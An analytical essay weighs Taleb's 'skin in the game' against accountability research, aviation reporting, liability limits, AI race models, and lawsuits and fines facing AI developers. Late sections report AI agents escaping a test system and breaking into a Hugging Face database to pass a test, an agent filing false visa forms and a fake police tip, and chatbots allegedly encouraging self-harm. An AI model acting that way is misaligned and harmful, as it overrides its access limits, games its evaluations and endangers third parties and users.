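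*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when having to answer to others reduces errors of judgment, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, where people answer for their results, from process accountability, where they answer for how they decided. Taleb's rule is a severe form of outcome accountability. Most of the experiments favoured process accountability, according to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014). People who expected to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly, judged probabilities better and were less inclined to keep spending on failing projects.

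That last finding, from a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, is shaky. Researchers who later repeated the experiment as closely as they could found no effect, even when they tried again with more people and stronger accountability. Staw's older work on how personal responsibility affects people's commitment to a failing project has held up somewhat better. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for it.

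Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory findings apply to real organizations. In most of the experiments, people who had to explain their methods didn't know which methods the evaluators preferred, so they prepared for any objection. Employees usually do know, and can protect themselves by following the approved procedure even if it is a bad one. The experimenters may also have treated people judged on their methods differently from people judged on their results. They often interviewed the first group, which suggests respect for their views, but simply scored or paid the second.

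A larger experiment avoided some of these problems. It ran from August 2014 to June 2015, during the fourth year of the forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence services. The 1,850 volunteers answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could change their forecasts at any time. They all had the same forecasting training. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, for their methods, or for both equally.

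Half of the method score was based on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half was based on how useful forecasters outside the experiment found the written explanations. The researchers compared the groups by averaging each group's forecasts and calculating a Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5 on a yes-or-no question.

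| Forecasters answered for | Error of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.33 | 10.6% |

Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did best, and their lead grew over time. Those held accountable for their methods wrote the most persuasive explanations but forecast less accurately. The difference between individual forecasters was small, and better guidelines might have removed it. Even so, the experiment contradicts the simple view that being accountable for results makes people think badly.

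The evidence from forecasters supports Taleb less than it first appears to, because they learned the result of a question about three times a month. Someone guarding against a disaster that comes once in fifty years gets almost no feedback. An evaluator who waits for results will have almost none to judge, and one who looks at methods may encourage the empty procedures that Meyer and Rowan described. In *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2017) considered a similar choice in American schools and recommended combining several kinds of accountability, with more weight on the judgment of fellow professionals.

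Taleb can also object that these experiments mostly concern people who have to satisfy an evaluator, whereas a trader who loses his own money can't argue the loss away. The distinction is fair, but losing money doesn't guarantee clear thinking. Carlos, the bond trader, bought more Russian bonds as their price fell.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Few people have more skin in the game than pilots, who risk dying in the same crashes as their passengers. Yet American aviation also depends on a promise not to punish many of the mistakes pilots report.

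According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people and organizations in aviation were not sharing enough information. Flying's *ASRS* identifies the crash as TWA Flight 514. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, responded in April 1975 with a voluntary reporting programme. Within four months it agreed to let the space agency NASA receive the reports instead. The FAA reasoned that people would report more freely if their reports did not go to the agency that could suspend their licences.

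The current rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else can send NASA a report of a hazard or a mistake. NASA removes the names, and returns the strip that identifies the sender without keeping a copy. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend a licence as long as:

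- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have known about it.

Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes them on with the sender's name attached.

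This protection is needed because the crew may be the only people who know that a near miss happened, whereas a crash leaves wreckage for investigators to study. Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000, and the FAA has a 5% chance of discovering his mistake without his help. Keeping quiet costs him $1,000 on average. If reporting guaranteed a suspension, it would cost him $20,000. Doubling the penalty would double the advantage of keeping quiet, from $19,000 to $38,000. Under the actual rules, reporting reduces his expected cost from $1,000 to nothing.

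Sharing the danger gives a pilot an excellent reason to avoid repeating a mistake, but it doesn't ensure that he reports it. He has already learned the lesson, and his report mainly helps other crews, who might otherwise have to learn it for themselves. Removing every pilot who admits a mistake would make underreporting worse, because the remaining pilots would include those who were better at hiding their mistakes.

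Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, puts the number of reports at more than 1.5 million. The figure shows that people use the system, but it doesn't measure how many crashes the reports have prevented. It also doesn't include everything that goes wrong, since pilots often file to protect themselves from a penalty and have less reason to file when they feel sure nobody noticed.

Taleb could accept all of this, because the programme leaves the pilot in the plane and doesn't protect people who are reckless or unfit to fly. It removes only a punishment that would keep other pilots from learning. But he would also have to accept that a system can become safer when some of the people in it lose less for their errors.

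### Judges with a stake

In some jobs, people consider any personal stake in the decision improper. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) concerned the mayor of North College Hill, Ohio, who tried people accused of breaking Prohibition laws and received a fee only if he convicted them. These fees and costs had brought him $696.35 on top of his salary, as the Court recalled in a similar case in 1972. The justices ruled unanimously in *Tumey* that a defendant cannot have a fair trial before a judge with a direct and substantial financial interest in convicting him.

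The mayor had a stake, but he did not have skin in the game in Taleb's sense, because he lost nothing by convicting an innocent person. It is harder to say what risk Taleb should want him to bear instead. If he were penalized for every wrongful conviction, he would have a reason to acquit everyone. A second penalty for freeing the guilty might restore the balance, but whoever imposed it would have to know who was guilty, and trials are held because that is usually uncertain.

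Other kinds of exposure also distort a judge's decisions. A judge who lost pay whenever a higher court overruled him would try to guess what that court wanted. An elected judge answers to voters, and may also owe something to the people who paid for the campaign. The head of a West Virginia coal company spent about $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the state's highest court. Benjamin then refused three times to withdraw from the company's appeal, and the court twice overturned the jury's verdict against the company. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that he should have withdrawn. The legal scholar Joshua Kastenberg argues that the rule from the mayor's case should also apply to the financing of judicial elections.

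Appeals make up for some of the exposure that judges lack. They correct the decision without penalizing the judge, though a judge may lose some reputation if other courts keep overruling him. The two sides bear the consequences of the decision, so the loser has a strong reason to search the judge's reasoning for errors, and higher judges can then check the same record. Appeals work as a substitute for skin in the game because so much of a trial is open to inspection. They don't refute Taleb and Sandis's narrower claim that nothing can replace skin in the game where the danger is hidden.

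Bank supervision is closer to the hidden case. Governments commonly forbid supervisors to own shares in the banks they supervise, for the same reason that a judge should not profit from a conviction. This takes away a reason to favour the bank but doesn't supply a reason to look hard at its loans. IndyMac's supervisor gave it a good rating for years, and the people who would eventually pay for its failure had no way to appeal. Science comes somewhere in between. A researcher should not profit from one answer, and other laboratories can repeat the experiment, as physicists did with Millikan's, but many results never get a second look. (An auditor whose client pays the bill has a problem much like the mayor's.)

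### Three kinds of exposure

A useful way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would happen to the decision-maker if nobody ever discovered the error.

| Exposure | Example | If nobody discovers the error | What the person has reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the harm itself | A pilot aboard the plane | The pilot may still die | Avoid the error |
| To punishment for being found out | A doctor who fears a lawsuit | The doctor loses nothing | Avoid the error, hide it, or do whatever is easiest to defend |
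| To a reward for one side of a dispute | A mayor who earns a fee for each conviction | The mayor keeps the fee | Decide for the side that pays |

Only exposure to the harm itself works without an observer, but it can't help someone who doesn't see the danger. Punishment depends on how easily other people can discover an error and how well they can judge it. A heavier penalty should mostly produce more care when discovery is likely, but much of its effect may be more concealment when discovery is unlikely. A reward for one side makes decisions worse even if everyone involved is competent and nobody hides anything.

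Many people risk both the harm their mistakes cause and a penalty for making them. A pilot who makes a mistake risks both a crash and a suspension, and the reporting programme reduces only the risk of suspension. The New England bankers' liability was a legal penalty, but it worked much like exposure to the harm itself, because a bank that can't repay its depositors can't hide that. A bad loan is easier to hide, at least while the banker can keep lending the borrower more money.

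## What if the loss is too large to pay or cannot be repeated?

When Elijah Drew's bank collapsed in 1877, the law made him liable for $140,000, but the regulator collected none of it. Someone who can't pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) worked out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this affects behaviour before an accident. A person who owns $30,000 will treat the risk of a $100,000 liability exactly like the risk of a $30,000 one, because either would take everything he has.

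### Losses beyond the decider's means

Suppose a workshop has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $5,000 safety device would cut that chance to 2%. The device prevents $8,000 of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But an owner with only $30,000 to lose would reduce his own expected loss by $2,400, so he doesn't buy it. Under strict liability, where people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, he would need more than $62,500 for the device to be worth buying. Under a negligence rule, where careful people owe nothing, he would need more than $50,000, because the device would free him from liability. Shavell proved that, in general, the negligence rule leads people to take proper care at a lower level of wealth than strict liability does, but neither rule works on people who own too little.

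A judgment-proof owner may also take on activities he should avoid entirely. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such owners also have less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought coverage for the full $100,000, 70 percent of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

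With the same limit, exposure no longer deters an agent from strategy B, which has steady gains and a rare loss of 200. An agent who bears a fifth of every gain and loss prefers the safer strategy A, but only because B's large loss would cost him 40. If he can lose at most 10, B is worth 12.8 to him and A only 2, so he chooses B. Exposure changes his choice only if he can lose more than 20.8.

Losses too large to pay are a serious difficulty for Taleb. The builder who saved $10,000 on a foundation needed to face a penalty of more than $10 million, which few builders have. Hammurabi avoided this problem by taking the builder's life, and Shavell observes that prison can deter people who have too little money for fines to deter them.

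### One gamble or a lifetime of them

A loss that takes everything also prevents recovery. Taleb distinguishes "ensemble probability", which describes many people taking a risk once, from "time probability", which describes one person taking it repeatedly. The reckless firms in the earlier example illustrate the difference. In the case where ruin was rare, each firm had a 99% chance of growing by 10% each year and a 1% chance of losing everything.

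Across a thousand such firms, capital grows by 8.9% in an average year. After a century, average capital per firm would be about 5,000 times its starting level, but 63% of the firms would have nothing. After five centuries, the average would be higher still, but more than 99% of the firms would be gone. The few survivors would hold all the capital, and a typical owner would have none.

Briggs, in *Taleb’s Curious Views On Probability*, objects that gamblers have always known this, and doubts that investors often confuse the two cases. The mathematics is old, and there are ordinary ways to manage such a risk. An investor who owned a small piece of every firm would receive close to the average, as long as the firms didn't all fail together. An owner who staked only half his wealth each year would never go broke, and his wealth would typically still grow by about 4% a year.

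Neither method helps a population that risks all its members at once, because it has no other populations to average its results with and can't risk only part of its survival.

### The case for prohibition

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) concluded in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that society should refuse risks of irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. Under their principle, if people suspect that an action could severely harm the public everywhere, those who propose it must show with near-certainty that it is safe. For other risks, they accept the usual weighing of costs and benefits.

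Their main argument is that anyone who accepts a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin because it seems reasonable has the same grounds for accepting it again. After about 6,900 exposures, ruin is more likely than not, and after 30,000 its probability is 95%. They conclude that society should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

They also argue that extinction lasts forever, so its harm is effectively infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Society also cannot wait for evidence. When a pedestrian dies crossing the road, other pedestrians may learn to be careful, but nobody would survive a global failure to learn from it.

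Taleb and colleagues would allow nuclear power in small quantities, because the damage from an accident is regional and engineers have studied the danger at length. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control. They do not object to vaccines.

Repetition makes ruin certain only if the risk keeps recurring and doesn't shrink too quickly. Even a grave danger doesn't make ruin certain if people face it only once. If the first exposure carries a 1% risk of ruin and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2%.

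A worse flaw in the argument from infinite cost is that it can't be used to compare two dangers. Suppose an asteroid has a 3% chance of destroying humanity, and a new technology would deflect it but has a 1% chance of destroying humanity itself. Both choices have an infinite expected cost, so the calculation can't show which is better, even though banning the technology would triple the chance of extinction. Taleb and colleagues reply that interventions tend to create new dangers, and that it is usually wiser to stop whatever is causing the threat. This is sensible for threats that people create, but an asteroid has no human cause to stop. They consider natural risks negligible because life has survived for three billion years, yet they also mention several mass extinctions. It would be better to choose whichever option has the lowest total chance of ruin.

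Another objection is that the principle could forbid almost anything. *My thoughts on AI safety*, a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, points out that people can imagine catastrophic consequences for many technologies, including video games and universal literacy. Taleb and colleagues can answer that a suspicion isn't enough without some way for the harm to spread. But they don't say how plausible that way has to be, and little experience could show that a suspected technology is safe. Almost 90% of American corn was already genetically modified in 2014, but they would view each harmless harvest as they view a survivor of Russian roulette, whose survival doesn't show that the game is safe. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends a milder rule: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Under that rule,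 people have to pay attention to small risks, but what they should do about them is left open.

Avoiding a risk can also lead to deaths. When supporters of modified crops said that they would prevent famine, Taleb and colleagues compared this argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argued that bad policy causes hunger, and that the corn America burns as ethanol could feed two-thirds of a billion people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the Russian roulette comparison for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He likens building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die anyway. If a person has 40 years left and successful surgery would give him 400, the surgery increases his life expectancy as long as its risk of death is below 90%.

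Bostrom's analysis leaves out the interests of people not yet born. His surgery analogy is also imperfect, because a surgeon asks for the patient's consent. Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to build such systems, calls this kind of case for haste abhorrent in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). Still, the analogy identifies a real gap in the precautionary argument, which treats inaction as the safe choice without counting the people who die as a result.

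### Developers who would die too

If an AI system killed everyone, its developers would die too, so they have skin in the game under a literal reading of Taleb's rule. They also meet the stricter standard that Taleb and Sandis set for money managers, because no bonus could compensate them for such a disaster.

A developer's own exposure is still tiny compared with the harm. Suppose he accepts a 1% risk of his own death for private gain, as some mountaineers do for pleasure. If the same risk falls on all 8.2 billion people, the expected toll is 82 million deaths, and his share of it is 0.01 deaths. If he values his life at $10 million, he would take the risk for any gain over $100,000, although humanity's expected loss at the same value per life is $820 trillion.

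An airline pilot also risks many passengers' lives and only one of his own. His passengers are reasonably safe because he gains almost nothing by flying dangerously. A shared fate protects other people when the decision-maker has little to gain from the risk. But a developer might gain a fortune or a place in history, and might also hope that superintelligence would extend his own life. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish people who value their survival should be willing to take even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

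Rivalry weakens restraint further. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it fails, the disaster harms every team equally.

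The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, while at 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and nobody knows anyone's, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a hundredth becomes one percentage point more likely to win. Winning instead of a rival is worth its safety level multiplied by its enmity. The cut also makes a disaster one percentage point more likely if the team wins, which happens once in every n races among n teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

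safety × enmity = 1/n

If this would put safety above 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster and the chance when every team knows every team's ability.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, abilities unknown | Chance of disaster, abilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

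All the teams would suffer in a disaster, yet in most of these cases they run a very high risk of one. Public knowledge raises the risk here because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the model's simple assumptions, in particular that carelessness always makes a team faster.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches an even bleaker result. Let V be the value of winning, p the chance that the AI is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each side and I the cost of deploying first. If the winner takes everything, then

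payoff from going first = pV − (1 − p)D − I

payoff from letting the rival go first = −(1 − p)D

The difference is pV − I, which doesn't depend on D. Even a terrible catastrophe gives neither side a reason to wait, because waiting doesn't prevent it.

Fear of the catastrophe can encourage a developer to race. If he thinks his own system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and his rival's has a 15% chance, going first seems to save 410 million lives in expectation. His rival may believe the reverse, and then both will hurry in order to reduce the risk. Tan calls this added motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster.

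Tan's result depends on assuming that the rival will go ahead regardless. If both sides could wait, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the two sides choose before the race begins, and cooperation is stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is against a racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

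*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a binding agreement might achieve. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that best served the companies' joint interests would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one company slowed down, the benefit would be much smaller.

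The 75% is an assumption from a published scenario. Gan also set the strength of the rivalry so that the companies would devote half their computing power to research. The model therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to explain that pace, not how strong it is. Some experimental evidence suggests that rivalry matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-person race, choosing between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind tended towards the unsafe choice. The risk was private, though, so the game didn't test whether the threat of a shared disaster would restrain them.

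Selection can't make up for this weak deterrence, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave no developers to select among. Developers would also be completely judgment-proof, because there would be no victims left to sue them and no court to hear the case.

### A one-in-ten estimate from inside Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence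 and was not clearly on track to find one. He was worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself, and wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as Manx Radio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reports.

Ten percent of 8.2 billion people is 820 million expected deaths. Hubinger was estimating the danger from AI in general, including other companies' systems, so the figure doesn't measure the risk added by Anthropic, let alone by his own work, which is meant to reduce the danger. But it does show that a company can keep developing AI while one of its senior safety researchers believes the result may kill him and everyone he knows. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned, so sharing the danger is not enough to stop even developers who are worried about it.

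They may have stayed because they think they can make the outcome safer. Tan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has justified keeping up with the most advanced competitors as a way to influence the industry's safety standards. This is the reasoning behind the saviour premium. It may be sincere and even correct, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a say. The writer Cal Newport objected to that lack of a say in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

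Axios reports that some critics think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. Taleb usually tests a forecaster by looking at his investments, but that fails here because no investment pays out after extinction. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity, since he gave up a job, though it doesn't show that he is right.

The precautionary principle would prohibit building superintelligence for now, without requiring anyone to settle on a number, because software can spread everywhere, extinction is irreversible, and by Hubinger's account nobody can yet show that superintelligence would be safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* describes a similar proposal, a ban until the technology is reliably safe and controllable and has public support.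 Bostrom's objection applies to both, because a long ban would also lead to deaths if superintelligence could have prevented them.

The 2014 paper doesn't discuss AI, and Taleb's remarks about AI to Bloomberg concern financial risk. In October 2024 he compared the AI boom to the dot-com era and said that today's leaders might not keep their lead (investingLive's *Taleb spoke with Bloomberg TV ICYMI*). In February 2026 he warned that the rally in AI shares had become fragile, that investors were giving too little attention to tail risk, and that some software companies could go bankrupt (The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*).

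## What do AI developers lose when their systems cause harm?

When an AI system causes serious harm without killing everyone, there are still victims to sue and a developer to pay them. But the people behind a developer have very different amounts at stake, and its founders or early investors may lose nothing even if the failure ruins the company.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Many of the lawsuits against chatbot developers concern people who died or harmed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot. In the best known, *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his plans instead of steering him towards help. OpenAI denied responsibility that November and argued that Adam had misused the product.

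Similar complaints followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports one from the mother of a user who died. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder sued in July, alleging that the chatbot had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

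Later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI and Altman. They say ChatGPT helped her cut her daily dose of an anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams to zero before she died. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* notes that no court has yet tested whether the change in dose contributed to her death.

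Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states shared lawyers and that large parts of their complaints were identical. Many of the claims resembled ones that Meta had settled in August. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints against OpenAI at about the same time.

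So far these new suits have brought OpenAI legal fees and bad publicity. Losing or settling would cost it much more, but to win, plaintiffs have to show that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult when a user was already ill or in distress. Altman is also a defendant, but he may not have to pay personally, because companies commonly cover their executives' legal costs and insure them against claims. Michael Perry paid only $1 million of his own money after IndyMac failed.

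### Who lost money at Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI, whose users chat with artificial characters, in 2021 after leaving Google. In 2023, investors put in $150 million and valued the company at $1 billion. The following year, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the technology and brought back both founders, along with about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees.

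Character.AI's investors were to receive $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. At that price, the $150 million invested in 2023 became about $375 million. Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. EM360Tech reports that Character.AI divided its ownership among its employees after buying out the investors.

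Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, before the Google deal. That October, after the founders had left, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, Google and both founders, alleging that her son's intimate conversations with the company's chatbots had led to his death. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Garcia later settled on undisclosed terms, so the public doesn't know how much she received or whether the founders paid any of it. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that her suit set off a wave of others.

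Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). But the company said in its bankruptcy filings that the business was unsustainable even without the legal costs, according to Koebler's (2026) *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

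Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which summarises Koebler's reporting, says the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in any month, which was too little to cover computing, let alone staff or lawyers. The lawsuits may have hastened the bankruptcy, but it is weak evidence that harming users puts a developer out of business.

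Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's app, brand and AI models at an auction in December. Character.AI put the winning bid at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The same buyer had agreed to pay $10 million in November (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*), so competition at the auction helped the creditors. Disney will pay a further $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims Character.AI holds. Both sales need the approval of the bankruptcy court, which will hold a hearing on December 7 and 8.

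Character.AI asked the bankruptcy court to let it sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, people with unsettled claims will generally have to seek payment from the money left in the bankruptcy, or from other defendants such as Google. Secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid first, then ordinary creditors, who usually include people suing over an injury, and then shareholders.

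Nobody yet knows how much they will get. The two sales should bring in about $45 million in cash. Suppose $10 million of that goes to creditors who are paid first, the company owes ordinary creditors $50 million, and a family wins an award of another $50 million. The family and the ordinary creditors would then receive about 35 cents on the dollar. The actual payout could be smaller, because the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. At that rate, it would lose $21 million to $24 million between filing and the planned completion of the sales on December 31, nearly as much as the buyer of the app is paying in cash.

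| Group | What they received or kept | Position in the bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Investors before the Google deal | About 2.5 times the last round's share price | Already bought out |
| Founders | Hundreds of millions of dollars for Shazeer, and jobs at Google for both | Had left two years earlier |
| Employees who stayed | Wages and a share of the ownership | Last in line as owners |
| Garcia | A settlement of undisclosed size | Settled before the filing |
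| People with unsettled claims | Nothing yet from those claims | Usually behind secured lenders and the costs of the case |

The employees who became owners therefore took over the investors' risk just before it turned out badly. Many had already quit because they doubted the company would survive. By the end, they had more at stake than the founders, although the founders had designed the product and led the company during its early growth.

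Executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had also taken out large sums before their banks collapsed. At Character.AI, the payment came after a user's death but before his mother sued. This shows that people can take their money out of a developer before anyone knows how much its product has harmed others. The timing doesn't show that the founders or investors expected a lawsuit, and Garcia's settlement didn't establish that anyone was at fault.

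The founders also stayed in the industry after the bankruptcy. Shazeer became a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, and OpenAI hired him in June 2026. *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Altman saying that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since OpenAI began.

### Fines of a million dollars

A state can fine a developer even if no victim sues. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For the smallest of these companies, the maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

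For the largest developers, it is far less. The writer Benjamin Todd calculated that by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. That is about $1 million every five minutes.

The fines also fall short of Taleb's test because they punish violations such as failing to publish a safety framework or concealing a serious incident, rather than the harm a system causes. Neither law requires a developer to compensate people its system has hurt. A developer that publishes a weak framework, follows it and reports its accidents on time may owe nothing under either law, however many people are injured.

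Even as a penalty for silence, $1 million may be too little. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million in lost sales, and there is a 50% chance that somebody else will expose the incident if the company keeps quiet. Keeping quiet would then cost $10.5 million on average, because the company would have a 50% chance of losing the same sales and paying the fine. The fine would have to exceed $20 million before reporting became cheaper, unless customers punished the cover-up more severely than the incident itself.

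### Agents that broke into a company and filed a false police tip

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from the test system and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that they did it to pass the test. Unless OpenAI compensated it, Hugging Face bore the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. OpenAI's visible loss was to its reputation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that OpenAI's management, not the AI, was responsible.

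In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal research agents had tried to fill out visa applications on State Department forms and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, reports that the agent left some of the visa fields blank, so officials never processed the applications, and that the police flagged the tip as spam. The governments involved may have lost a little staff time. A more convincing tip could have wasted much more of it, or put an innocent person under suspicion.

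Anthropic told the governments months after the events. It seems to have discovered them only shortly before, while reviewing its agents' old activity logs. In response, the White House ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to immediately disclose any similar incidents they knew of and to help the affected organizations repair any damage. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to requiring anything of the AI companies, since it had presented everything before that as voluntary.

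The duty to help with repairs would make developers bear part of the loss. The duty to disclose covers only incidents they know about, so it gives them little reason to search their logs. State reporting deadlines have a similar weakness. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers a critical safety incident, and New York will allow 72 hours. The visa forms would probably not have counted as critical under California's law, since its definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

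Anthropic itself discovered what its agent had done. If disclosure brings a developer only blame, other developers may decide to look less carefully. American aviation handles this problem better. It rewards pilots who come forward, and its reporting deadline runs from the date when they should have known about a violation, so they gain nothing by trying not to find out.

Developers seem to fear the consequences of a larger incident. Kahn cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were privately rehearsing how to handle the political and public backlash from a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, power or water. Axios gave no specific sources. If the report is true, the executives expect to have something to lose, but preparing for the backlash would not prevent the attack.

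### What insurance covers

Insurers have been trying to limit how much they could lose from AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude harm linked to AI. AIG said it had no immediate plan to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

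These exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. If a shop's chatbot gives dangerous advice and the shop's insurance excludes AI, the shop bears the loss and has more reason to demand safe products from the developer. It may also be unable to compensate the customer who followed the advice.

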